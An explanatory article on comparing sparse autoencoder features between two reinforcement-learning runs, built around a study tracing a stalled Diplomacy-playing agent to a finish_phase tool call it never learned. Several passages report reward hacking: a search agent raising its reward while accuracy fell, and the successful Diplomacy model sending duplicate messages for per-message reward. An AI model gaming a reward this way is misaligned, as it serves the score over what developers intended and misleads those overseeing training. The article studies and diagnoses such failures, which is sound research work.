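# Comparing sparse autoencoder features between two training runs to find why one failed

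## Background on training runs, failure and sparse autoencoders

Comparing sparse autoencoder features between two training runs is a method for finding out why one attempt to train a language model failed when a similar one succeeded. The method mainly analyzes the text that the model wrote during each run. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network attached to a language model, turns that text into thousands of features, many of which represent something a person can name, such as "asks a question" or "calls a tool". The features that differ most between the runs point to possible causes of the failure. The only published case of a failed run so far is in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which traced a stalled run in the board game Diplomacy to a tool call that the model never learned to use correctly.

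### Training by reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, determine how likely each possible next token is. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given a correct answer to copy. A scoring program assigns the attempt a number, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and the environment's responses.

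*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs on small budgets, describes one training step. The software draws a batch of prompts, and the current model makes several attempts at each, which takes most of the time. A reward function scores the attempts, and the software converts the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each attempt was than a baseline. It then raises or lowers the probability of the tokens in each attempt, with a cap on how far one step can move them. The updated model generates the next batch of attempts, and the cycle repeats for a few dozen to several thousand steps. Because the model learns from its own attempts, a small early difference between two runs changes the data each learns from next, and the difference can grow.

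The baseline matters because a reward means little by itself. A score of 0.7 could be a triumph on a hard question or a fumble on an easy one. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts the prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without that network. As Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it compares each answer with its peers from the same prompt. For a group of K trajectories with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of trajectory i is

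Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) / K

Suppose four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and the update makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the two wrong ones less likely. The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which gives +1, −1, −1 and +1. Yan and colleagues only subtract the mean, as does *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which follows a variant called Dr. GRPO.

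Under this formula, if all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, whether the attempts were all right or all wrong. When the reward covers the whole trajectory, every token in it gets the same advantage, so a good move and a blunder in the same game are encouraged or discouraged equally.

### What a failed run looks like

In some failed runs, the reward never rises. Verma's first serious attempt had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was too hard for the model, and when every attempt in a group scores zero, training has no direction in which to improve. Other runs improve at first and then level off. When Verma rewarded a search agent only for correct final answers, its score rose until about step 2,000 and then stayed below that of a smaller published model.

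A collapse is more abrupt. The usual warning is a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how probability concentrates on a few tokens, the model stops exploring new lines of reasoning, and training can settle early on a poor solution. In one of Verma's coding runs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the attempts within a group became identical. Entropy also falls when a model gets better at a task and becomes more certain, so the training recipe in *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on research agents, diagnoses collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. Training then resumes from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, with changed settings.

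Reward hacking is harder to see because the reward looks fine. A reward function is a formula meant to capture what the developer wants, and a model can score well on it without doing what the developer wants. Verma gave the search agent credit for correct answers and separate credit for behaviour such as grounding its answers in retrieved text. By step 1,000, the training reward was about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that when reward hacking is deliberately provoked, the training reward keeps climbing while a cleaner measure of quality falls or levels off.

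A reward curve shows that a run stalled and roughly when, but each point averages a whole batch of trajectories, so very different faults can produce the same shape. Verma records flat rewards caused by a task that was too hard, by attempts that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and by a software fault that kept updated weights from reaching the program that generates attempts. A developer can also mistake a working run for a failed one. One 32-billion-parameter model earned zero reward on 70% of its steps and Verma was ready to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the rest.

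Equal scores can also come from opposite behaviour. Verma describes two versions of the search agent with the same accuracy. One answered from what it found by searching, while the other ignored the search tool and answered from memory. Anyone reading the trajectories would see the difference at once, but there are too many to read. Yan and colleagues had 6,400 from their two runs, at around 50,000 tokens each, or about 300 million tokens of play.

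### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, which encode information about the text so far. There are often several thousand per layer. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and most neurons respond to more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper proposes that this happens because of superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few features apply to any one piece of text.

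A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Write x for the activations on one token, a list of d numbers. The encoder computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

where W is a grid of learned weights, b a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z has m entries, with m much larger than d, and each entry is the strength of one feature. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features, as x̂ = W′z + b′. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

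‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of feature strength, so a larger λ leaves more entries at zero. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries. Bricken and colleagues expanded 512 neurons into 4,096 features in the version they studied most closely.

In a toy example of the arithmetic, a layer has two neurons and its SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0) for offers, (0, 1) for threats and (−0.6, −0.8) for tool calls. The offsets are zero. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

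| What the text contains | x | Wx | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, −1.2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Tool call, strength 5 | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (−3, −4) | 0 |
| Offer 2 and threat 3 | (2, 3) | (2, 3, −3.6) | (2, 3, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 |
| Offer 2 and tool call 5 | (−1, −4) | (−1, −4, 3.8) | (0, 0, 3.8) | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 |

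In the first three rows, two neurons carry three features without loss. In the last row, the offer and the tool call point in partly opposite directions, and the offer is zero in z while the tool call is too weak. A feature value of zero therefore does not prove that the concept was absent from the text. Real SAEs with tens of thousands of features also make this kind of error.

The sparse autoencoder learns the directions during training. Another language model then proposes a label for each feature by comparing passages where the feature is active with passages where it is not. These labels are guesses and are sometimes bad.

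Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are worth using. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations in which SAEs lost to simpler methods at detecting a given concept or steering a model towards one. They argue that those tests cover only concepts the researcher has already named, and that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Diagnosing an unexplained training failure is that kind of search. If the developer already suspects that the model is not using a particular tool, counting the tool calls is quicker than using an SAE.

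### Feature diffs, AUC and root causes

A feature diff is a ranking of features by how differently they behave in two sets of transcripts or in two models. The simplest version compares the percentage of trajectories in which each feature is active. If a feature is active in 70% of the good run's trajectories and 20% of the failed run's, its difference is 50 percentage points, and it ranks above a feature with a difference of 10 points.

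Another common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other, with ties counting as half. Suppose a feature has strengths 5, 3 and 2 in three trajectories from the good run, and 4, 1 and 0 in three from the failed run. The good run's trajectory has the higher value in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect separation, and a value near 0 means that the feature separates the runs well but is stronger in the failed run. The score can also be the output of a classifier that combines, for example, twenty features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same idea to single features, under the name "feature quality", to measure how well each one tracks a known concept.

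A high AUC means that two sets are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't explain why one of them did badly. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) sorted GRPO trajectories into high-reward and low-reward groups and found SAE features that separated them cleanly. These features mostly detected whether a solution was finished, rather than whether its reasoning was good. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. Three surface cues (length, a closed reasoning section and the box) reached an AUC of 0.70 without an SAE.

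A developer wants to find the root cause, which is a difference between the runs that, if corrected in the failed run, would have let it succeed. Because this definition concerns a run that never happened, the direct way to check a suspected cause is to correct it and train again. Verma did this with the hacked search agent. The run broke down around step 1,302 as its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, so the limit seemed to be the cause. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse had returned by step 1,416 because length was a symptom. When Verma changed the reward so that good behaviour counted only alongside a correct answer, the hacking stopped, which is much better evidence that the reward was at fault.

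In practice, a correction often doesn't isolate a single root cause. Verma rescued the coding run whose entropy collapsed by changing the rule that caps each update and adding a penalty for drifting from the original model. The entropy held, but because Verma made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which was needed. A run may also have several root causes, if fixing any one of them would have saved it. If only fixing two problems together would have saved it, neither counts as a root cause alone. Features add another difficulty because they describe text and can't be corrected directly. Someone has to change a prompt, a setting, the reward or the environment, and must still work out what to change even when a feature points in the right direction.

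### Comparing transcripts or comparing models

The activations behind a feature diff can come from two places. In a transcript comparison, a separate language model, the reader model, processes the saved text of both runs, and its own SAE supplies the features. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the same reader model can be used whichever model wrote the text. They used one to compare the answers of leading chatbots and found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine others. These features describe the transcripts and give no direct evidence about the internal workings of the model that wrote them. For example, an active threat feature means that the reader model detected a threat in the text. A transcript comparison will therefore miss any change in the trained model that doesn't affect its text.

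Model diffing compares the trained models' own activations, usually on the same input text. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks SAE features this way. Training generally strengthened features for formatting and weakened features for content, and in one maths model the weakened features included several for malformed characters and runaway blank lines. Model diffing needs checkpoints, whereas comparing transcripts needs only text. But the features in model diffing belong to the model under study, so a researcher can add one to its activations (steering) or remove it (ablation) and see whether the behaviour changes. Yan and colleagues compared transcripts, using a reader model from Google's Gemma family that was unrelated to the Qwen model they had trained.

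## The Diplomacy experiment that traced a failed run to one tool call

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of one country and compete for 34 supply centres, which determine how many units a country can keep on the board. A player who holds 18 centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously, and the rules resolve conflicts without dice. A lone army can't dislodge another, so an attacker needs supporting units, often from a neighbour who may have promised the same help to the other side. Yan and colleagues studied the "full-press" version, in which players negotiate by message before they write their orders.

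A game year has two movement phases, in spring and autumn. A retreat phase follows either of them if an attack has forced a unit out. The year ends with an adjustment phase, in which countries build or disband units to match the number of centres they hold. Centres change hands only at the end of autumn, so a country that moves well in spring gains nothing until then.

### The agent and its tools

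Language models can play Diplomacy without special training, though not very well. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a text version of the board and found that the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. One small model used 58.9% of its orders to keep units where they were, and more aggressive prompts reduced that share. Results varied a lot from game to game, so the researchers had each model play 20 games before comparing scores.

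Three of the same researchers worked with Yan on the training study, which used a different setup. The runs came from Good Start Labs, whose model page, *Diplomacy RL*, describes a 25-step run from December 2025 with the same base model and matching settings. This is probably the good run, since its reward kept rising, but the company doesn't say so. Details found only on that page therefore probably apply to the paper's runs, but this isn't certain.

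According to Good Start Labs, the model plays France, and six copies of another language model, Grok-4-fast, play the other countries and don't learn during training. The model acts by calling one of twelve tools. Some fetch information, such as the board state, the legal orders for each unit or the text of the rules. Others send and check messages, or write and read a private diary that persists through the game. The model uses submit_all_orders to submit its orders for the current phase and a separate tool, finish_phase, to declare that it is done with the phase, so it can submit good orders and still not end its phase. Each game lasts at most ten phases, and the model gets at most 40 turns in each.

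The model itself was Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 235 billion weights, of which about 22 billion are in use for any one token. Adjusting all of them would be very expensive, so the developers used LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each original grid of weights W alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner grids:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. These runs used a rank of 32, so B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together they hold about 262,000 numbers, 1.6% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so both runs could start from the same public model and differ only in these small additions.

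### What the reward paid for

The reward came from several sources, which Good Start Labs lists with their amounts.

| Event | Effect on reward |
|---|---|
| Gaining a supply centre | +1.0 |
| Losing a supply centre | −1.0 |
| Each centre held above three, in every phase | +0.2 |
| Each message sent in a movement phase | +0.02 |
| Each message sent in a retreat or adjustment phase | −0.05 |
| Each malformed tool call | −0.1 |
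| Running over the length limit for the whole game | −0.5 |

France begins with three centres, so it earns nothing for holding its starting position. If it captures two centres in one phase and sends six messages during the negotiations, it earns 2.0 for the captures, 0.4 for holding two extra centres and 0.12 for the messages, or 2.52 in total. If it then keeps both centres through an adjustment phase without sending anything, it earns another 0.4. An early capture is worth more than a late one because France earns the holding reward for more phases before the game ends.

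Ten phases cover only two to three game years, which is too short for anyone to reach 18 centres, so the reward mostly measures how well France opens the game. The reward also gives no direct credit for calling finish_phase. Reinforcement learning can still teach the model to call it, but only if games where the model ends its phases properly tend to score higher than others in the same group.

### When the two runs parted

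Each run had 25 steps, and at every step the model played eight GRPO groups of 16 games. This came to 128 games per step, 3,200 per run and 6,400 across the two runs, at a total cost of about $30,000.

For the first eight steps, neither reward curve showed a problem. From step 9, the good run kept improving while the other levelled off. Yan and colleagues then went back through the transcripts to see whether the runs had started to behave differently before step 9.

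They selected 20 SAE features and used them to train a classifier that guesses which run a game came from. The classifier was a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature's strength by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀

It then converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), that the game came from the good run. Before fitting the weights, the researchers put the features on a common scale so that those with large values wouldn't dominate. They then divided the games into five parts, fitted the weights on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test (five-fold cross-validation). They did this separately for each training step.

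The classifier's AUC was at least 0.8 at step 6, then climbed quickly and was almost perfect after step 9. So for about three steps, the text of the games showed a difference between the runs that their average rewards did not.

A single feature accounted for most of the difference between the runs. Its activation stayed roughly constant throughout training in the failed run, but in the good run it moved sharply away from that level, starting at step 6. The researchers read the passages where the feature was active and found that it corresponded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase, which the model had learned only in the good run.

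"Roughly constant" doesn't mean zero. The failed model may have gone on ending phases correctly about as often as it did at the start, without getting any better at it. It also may have learned a good deal else. Good Start Labs gives these averages for its run:

| Step | Reward | Supply centres | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 3.93 | 117 |
| 6 | 4.39 | 4.29 | 140 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 4.68 | 170 |
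| 18 | 6.42 | 4.81 | 181 |
| 24 | 7.01 | 4.87 | 221 |

If this is the good run, its reward had already doubled by step 6. The failed run's reward was comparable until step 9, so it must have roughly doubled too, even without the improvement in ending phases. On that reading, poor use of the tool limited how much the model could learn but didn't prevent it from learning.

### How a missing tool call could hold the reward down

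Yan and colleagues don't measure how the tool affected the reward, so any explanation has to be inferred from the rules of the environment. The simplest explanation is that the model wasted turns. A model that never ends a phase uses all 40 turns in each, or 400 turns for a full game. Good Start Labs also capped each game at 32,000 tokens, which would leave 80 tokens per turn, and a single diplomatic message can use that up. The model would hit the cap partway through the game, receive the penalty of 0.5 and lose whatever it could have earned in the remaining phases. A France with five centres that missed the last four phases would lose 1.6 in reward for holding centres alone, and perhaps the reward for an autumn's captures as well.

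The numbers in this account are uncertain. Games in the two runs averaged around 50,000 tokens, which exceeds the length cap, so the cap may count only part of the text, or the settings may have differed. It also isn't clear what the environment does when a phase reaches its fortieth turn. If it simply advances the game, and the length cap doesn't interfere, the model loses only time.

The model's reward also depends on what it does with its spare turns. If it sends one message on every turn of a phase it can't end, it gains 0.80 in a movement phase, as much as it would get for holding four extra centres, but loses 2.00 in a retreat or adjustment phase. A model that knows how to end phases can keep sending messages when they earn reward and end the phase quickly when they reduce it. If the failed model was trying to call finish_phase but getting the format wrong, it would have lost 0.1 on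 every attempt.

The turn counts in the table above also complicate the idea that the tool saves turns, because games grew from 117 turns to 221 as the run improved. If all ten phases were played each time, the model went from about 12 turns per phase to 22, which is well under the limit but less efficient. However, 117 turns is also about what a model would use if it spent 40 turns on each of three phases and then ran out of room. In that case, games got longer because the model got further into them. Counting the completed phases per game in both runs would show which explanation is right.

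### What the paper leaves open

Yan and colleagues don't report whether or how the settings of the two runs differed, which is the largest gap in their account. Two runs with identical settings can diverge by chance. But if the failed run had, say, a different learning rate or an older version of the environment, that would be a more likely root cause, and the trouble with finish_phase would be one of its symptoms. Good Start Labs gives the learning rate and the exact version of the environment's code for its run. Readers could check this if they had the same information about the failed run.

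The paper also doesn't explain why one run never learned the tool. Chance is a plausible explanation, given how GRPO works. Suppose the untrained model ends its phases properly in only 1% of games. A group of 16 would then have a 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, chance of containing no such game to reinforce. About 28% of steps would have no example in any of their 128 games. A good example also helps only if its game scores above the group's average. One run could get a few lucky examples around step 5 and build on them, while another gets them in games that France loses for unrelated reasons. The 1% is an invented figure, but the real rate could be measured from the transcripts. If it were 30% in both runs from the start, this explanation would be much weaker.

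The paper also doesn't describe any attempt to rescue the failed run. An obvious one would be to add a line about finish_phase to the instructions, or a small reward for using it, and retrain from the start. If the reward then kept climbing past step 9, that would be strong evidence that the tool was a root cause. The researchers describe causal relationships in their work as "largely untested".

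The researchers don't say in the paper whether they picked the 20 features on separate data. Cross-validation gives an unbiased score only if the test games played no part in any earlier decision, including which features to use. This matters here because the researchers had many features to pick from and relatively few games. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026), the team's blog post, says that most of the analysis used a subset of 1,800 games, or 36 per run at each step. With samples of that size, the AUC of a meaningless feature will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The best of 10,000 such features would reach about 0.75 by luck, and a combination of the best 20 would probably do better.

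I wouldn't conclude from this that the result is an accident. Luck in choosing features should also have raised the scores before step 6, so it doesn't easily explain the jump. The main feature also corresponds to a specific action that matters in the game, which noise features usually don't. The AUC of 0.8 at step 6 could still be somewhat too high, in which case the warning may not have come three steps early.

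### A warning found in hindsight

The researchers already knew which run had failed when they trained the classifier, and they needed to know because it learns from games labelled by run. Someone watching the failed run at step 6 could have made the same comparison only if they already had data from a good run, and even then a high AUC wouldn't have shown that anything was wrong. Two successful runs also drift apart, as one model starts making threats and the other starts writing long diary entries, and a classifier could learn to tell them apart just as well. Yan and colleagues had one good run and one bad one, so they couldn't measure how often such a divergence is harmless. They leave using features to monitor and correct a live run to future work.

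The head start was also fairly short. Good Start Labs says its run took 95 hours, or just under four hours per step, so three steps come to about 11 hours. In practice the head start might save more time than that, since few developers would abandon a run at the first step where its reward fell behind.

A short script would have found the same problem. The model writes its tool calls as text, with the tool's name in a fixed place, so a script can count the calls to finish_phase in every game and plot the average for each run. Checking which calls succeeded takes only a little more work. The plot would need no reader model or SAE, and it would be easier to trust than a feature whose meaning someone had to work out by reading examples.

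Developers also notice this kind of behaviour without SAEs. In *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO*, Dumitru, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out office tasks with tools such as calendars and databases. Before training, the model often reached its step limit without calling the tool that ends the task. After training, most attempts ended with a call to that tool. The share of tasks on which the model met at least three quarters of the requirements rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. The model also chose tools better and repeated itself less, so the improvement can't be credited to the finish call alone. Still, the example suggests that these models commonly learn when to stop, and that it is sensible to count finish calls from the first training step.

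The argument for the SAE is that nobody has to suspect finish_phase beforehand. But there were twelve tools, so a developer could have counted the calls to each without suspecting any of them. The SAE would have a clearer advantage if the fault had been in something with no fixed form, such as how the model negotiated.

### Duplicate messages in the good run

The good run also had a problem, a small case of reward hacking. One of the SAE features that Yan and colleagues found in it tracked the model sending duplicate messages. The reward explains this well enough, since a message in a movement phase earns 0.02 whether or not it contains anything new, and repeating the last one is easy.

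While investigating by hand, the researchers noticed that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A second feature tracked these entries, and its activation rose and fell closely with the first feature's. They confirmed both patterns with simple text searches (regular expressions). They interpret the diary entries as a spillover, in which a rewarded habit spreads to "structurally similar but unrewarded actions".

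That may be right, but the correlation has other possible explanations. If games with many duplicate messages scored well and some of them happened to contain duplicate diary entries, GRPO would have reinforced both, even if the model had never connected the two. Games also became longer during the run, which left more room for all kinds of repetition. Training again without the reward for messages could help separate these explanations. If the duplicate diary entries disappeared along with the duplicate messages, the reward caused both, but that still wouldn't show whether the habit had spread from messages to diary entries or GRPO had reinforced both because they occurred in the same games.

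The size of the reward for each message affects how seriously to take the hacking. The paper gives it as 0.02, but the blog post *Data-centric interp on RL environments* gives 0.2. A model would need 50 messages at 0.02 to match the reward for capturing one supply centre, but only five at 0.2, and 35 messages at 0.2 would account for the entire average reward at the end of the run. Good Start Labs also lists 0.02, so 0.2 is probably a mistake.

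Even at 0.02 each, messages may have contributed quite a lot to the good run's higher reward. Between the first and last rows of the table above, the average reward rose by 4.81, while France gained only 0.94 more centres. If those are the counts at the end of each game, capturing the extra centres is worth 0.94, and holding them for all ten phases would add at most 1.88. Earlier captures and fewer penalties could explain some of the remaining two points or so, but so could 100 more messages per game. Good Start Labs had no separate test of playing strength, so "good" here means only that the training reward went up. A developer who uses such a run as the standard for a failed one should expect some of the differences to be tricks that raise the reward without improving play, which the failed run was better off without.

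## Turning transcripts into feature activations

To find the finish_phase feature, Yan and colleagues first turned tens of millions of tokens of play into numbers that a program could compare. They ran a reader model, Google's open Gemma 3 27B, over each saved game in short, overlapping windows. They then took its activations at layer 31, about halfway through the network, and passed them through a ready-made SAE with about 262,000 features. They kept only the strongest features on each token and counted only tokens the agent had written.

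### Reading one model's text with another

Gemma can label the games even though it took no part in them. A language model learns to predict the next token in all kinds of text, and to do that well it has to represent the topic, the tone and what the writer is trying to do, including when the writer is Qwen.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on sets of texts whose differences they already knew, using Llama 3.3 70B as the reader. Some were descriptions of films from different genres, and others were answers that one model had written in different tones. GPT-5 scored how well the five features whose frequency differed most between the sets matched the known difference, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same. The average score was 0.75 for the films and 0.8 for the tones.

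Features can also detect properties that a text has but doesn't mention. When the researchers searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", a conventional search by meaning returned a document about loops, while the SAE search returned one that kept repeating a French phrase. This helps with failed runs, because transcripts in which a model has started to repeat itself rarely mention the repetition.

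However, Gemma can label only what Qwen wrote down. The saved games include the agent's private reasoning, so Gemma can label a plan to betray an ally if the agent wrote it there. If the plan existed only in Qwen's activations, Gemma would have only a friendly promise to label.

Gemma's SAE may also be weaker on Diplomacy transcripts, which are full of tool calls and province names. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained it on text like Gemma's own training data, then on Gemma's answers to prompts from two public chat collections. The transcripts don't look much like either. Jiang and colleagues got their best search results on texts similar to their SAE's training data, so features for common behaviour, such as asking a question, are probably more reliable here than features for actions specific to the game.

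### Short windows and long plans

Each window held 1,024 tokens and started 512 tokens after the previous one, so a game of 50,000 tokens gave about 97 windows. Gemma's activations on a token depend only on that token and the earlier ones in the window, so without overlap, the first token of every window would have no context. The overlap ensures that every token after the first 512 in the game appears in at least one window with 512 or more tokens before it, but it also means Gemma has to process almost every token twice.

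A window of this length is similar to the 1,024-token sequences on which McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs, but it covers very little of a game. If a game has ten phases, each takes up about 5,000 tokens, so a window holds about a fifth of a phase. Suppose France promises Germany in spring to stay out of Burgundy, then moves there in autumn. No window contains both the promise and the move, so unless the agent mentions the promise again, no feature can respond to France breaking it. Adding up each feature's activations over the whole game doesn't help, because the total doesn't preserve the order of events.

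Yan and colleagues also had a language model summarize whole games, which revealed broader patterns such as coordinated alliances against Germany. The SAE was better at detecting local habits, such as issuing ultimatums. The fault in the failed run was easy to detect with short windows because a tool call and the turns leading up to it usually fit inside one. A run that failed because the model couldn't keep to a strategy would be much harder to diagnose this way. The researchers suggest SAEs with longer context windows as future work.

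### From activations to features

The SAE came from Gemma Scope 2, a free collection that Google released for the Gemma 3 models. On each token, it turns 5,376 activations into about 262,000 feature values, nearly all of them zero. It uses a rule called JumpReLU to decide which ones are zero. If a is a feature's value before the rule applies, then

z = a if a > θ, and z = 0 otherwise

where θ is a positive threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature. With a threshold of 2, a value of 1.5 becomes 0 and a value of 2.5 stays at 2.5. An ordinary ReLU would keep both. It could silence the weaker one only with a lower offset, which would weaken the stronger one too. JumpReLU leaves strong responses intact, but a faint sign of a threat then looks the same as no threat.

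The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 also use a different sparsity penalty from the one described earlier. It depends on how many features are active rather than on their total strength, and pushes that number towards a target. For layer 31, McDougall and colleagues offer SAEs with targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features per token, and Yan and colleagues used the one with a target of 50. A second penalty discourages features active on a large share of all tokens, since these would give little information about any particular passage.

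The SAE was also trained with the Matryoshka method, in which it has to reconstruct the activations from a small group of its features, then from larger groups that each contain the previous one. The small group has to cover broad concepts, and the features added later cover narrower ones. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this reduces feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words starting with L that doesn't activate on "lion" because another feature already covers that word.

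Absorption could make a comparison between runs misleading. For example, a general feature for tool calls might not activate on finish_phase because that tool has its own feature. A run that learned to end its phases might then seem to make a smaller share of tool calls than before. Matryoshka training makes this less likely, but a developer should still look at related features together.

After the SAE processes a token, the pipeline keeps only the strongest features, up to a limit of 100 per token according to the paper or 250 according to the team's blog post. This saves storage space, and either limit should lose little accuracy because the SAE aims for about 50 active features per token. The amount of saved data supports this. The team stored about 6 billion values for 1,800 games, or about 67 per token if games average 50,000 tokens, and half that if they saved both readings of each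 token. Some tokens will still have more active features than the limit, and the pipeline drops the weakest ones.

### Keeping only the agent's words

Much of a saved game is text the agent didn't write, including its instructions, descriptions of the board, the rules and messages from the other six countries. Yan and colleagues discarded the features on this text using a role mask, which records where each token came from. Without the mask, the environment's text would count as the agent's behaviour. If the agent in one run checked its messages more often, for example, more of its opponents' threats would appear in the transcript, and the threat feature would activate more even if the agent had threatened nobody.

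The mask can also remove the best evidence of a fault. When the environment rejects a tool call, the error message is part of the environment's text, so if the failed run used a broken version of the environment, the clearest signs of it would be in the discarded tokens. The summaries covered whole games and showed that tool errors became less common during training. A developer could get similar evidence from the SAE by comparing the environment's tokens separately, which would take little extra compute because Gemma has to process them anyway.

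The environment's text still affects the features on any agent tokens that follow it, despite the masking, because the researchers applied the mask after Gemma had processed the window. For example, an agent's reply to an error message may activate a feature for errors, even if the reply is sensible.

Gemma processes the transcript from left to right, so its activations on a finish_phase call can't depend on whether the environment then accepts the call. A feature for "correct use" of the tool must therefore respond to the form of the call, to the events before it, or to what the agent writes afterwards. This is another reason to check the feature against a count of successful calls.

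### Smaller readers and other layers

Yan and colleagues chose layer 31 because earlier research had found the most meaningful features in the middle of a model, and they chose this SAE partly for its size. They tested how much these choices mattered by adding features from layers 16 and 40 of the same model and from the middle layers of the 12B and 4B versions of Gemma. They also ran the original SAE on summaries of the games, with and without the exact tool calls.

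They pooled all these features and grouped similar ones into hypotheses about how the agent changed during training. They then tested whether each hypothesis helped a language model tell early excerpts from late ones. With the pooled features, 94% of the hypotheses helped significantly, compared with 90% (26 of 29) for the original SAE alone. One more success would have raised the 90% to 93%. The success rate also varied little between readers, layers and types of text.

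These results suggest that a developer could start with the 4-billion-parameter reader, which takes much less compute to run, because its hypotheses were about as likely to hold up as those from the other readers. But the results don't show how many real changes each reader missed. A small reader could produce ten sound hypotheses and still have no feature for the fault that stopped the run. The test compared early and late play within the successful run, so it doesn't directly measure how well any reader would explain a failed one.

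### Another SAE would give different features

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features of each pair one to one and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

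By this standard, two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Larger SAEs overlapped less, and training for longer increased the overlap. Gemma Scope 2's SAE is even larger, but its design and training differ, so its overlap could be higher or lower than these figures.

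Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted quite accurately where it would be active. The closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE can therefore miss concepts that another would find.

For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged the SAE's reconstructions much less than removing stable ones.

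As a group, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, so the SAEs had mostly divided the same information in different ways. This is reassuring if features serve only as text labels, since two different sets of labels can both describe a game correctly. How an SAE divides the information can still change what a developer notices. Suppose a behaviour is 30 percentage points more common in the good run's games. A single feature for that behaviour would show the full difference. If another SAE splits it into three features that each cover a third of those games, each differs by only 10 points and may be too far down the list for anyone to read.

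The finish_phase feature could have this problem, since unstable features respond to surface details such as a tool's name. Another SAE would probably still detect the difference between the runs, but perhaps through several weaker features.

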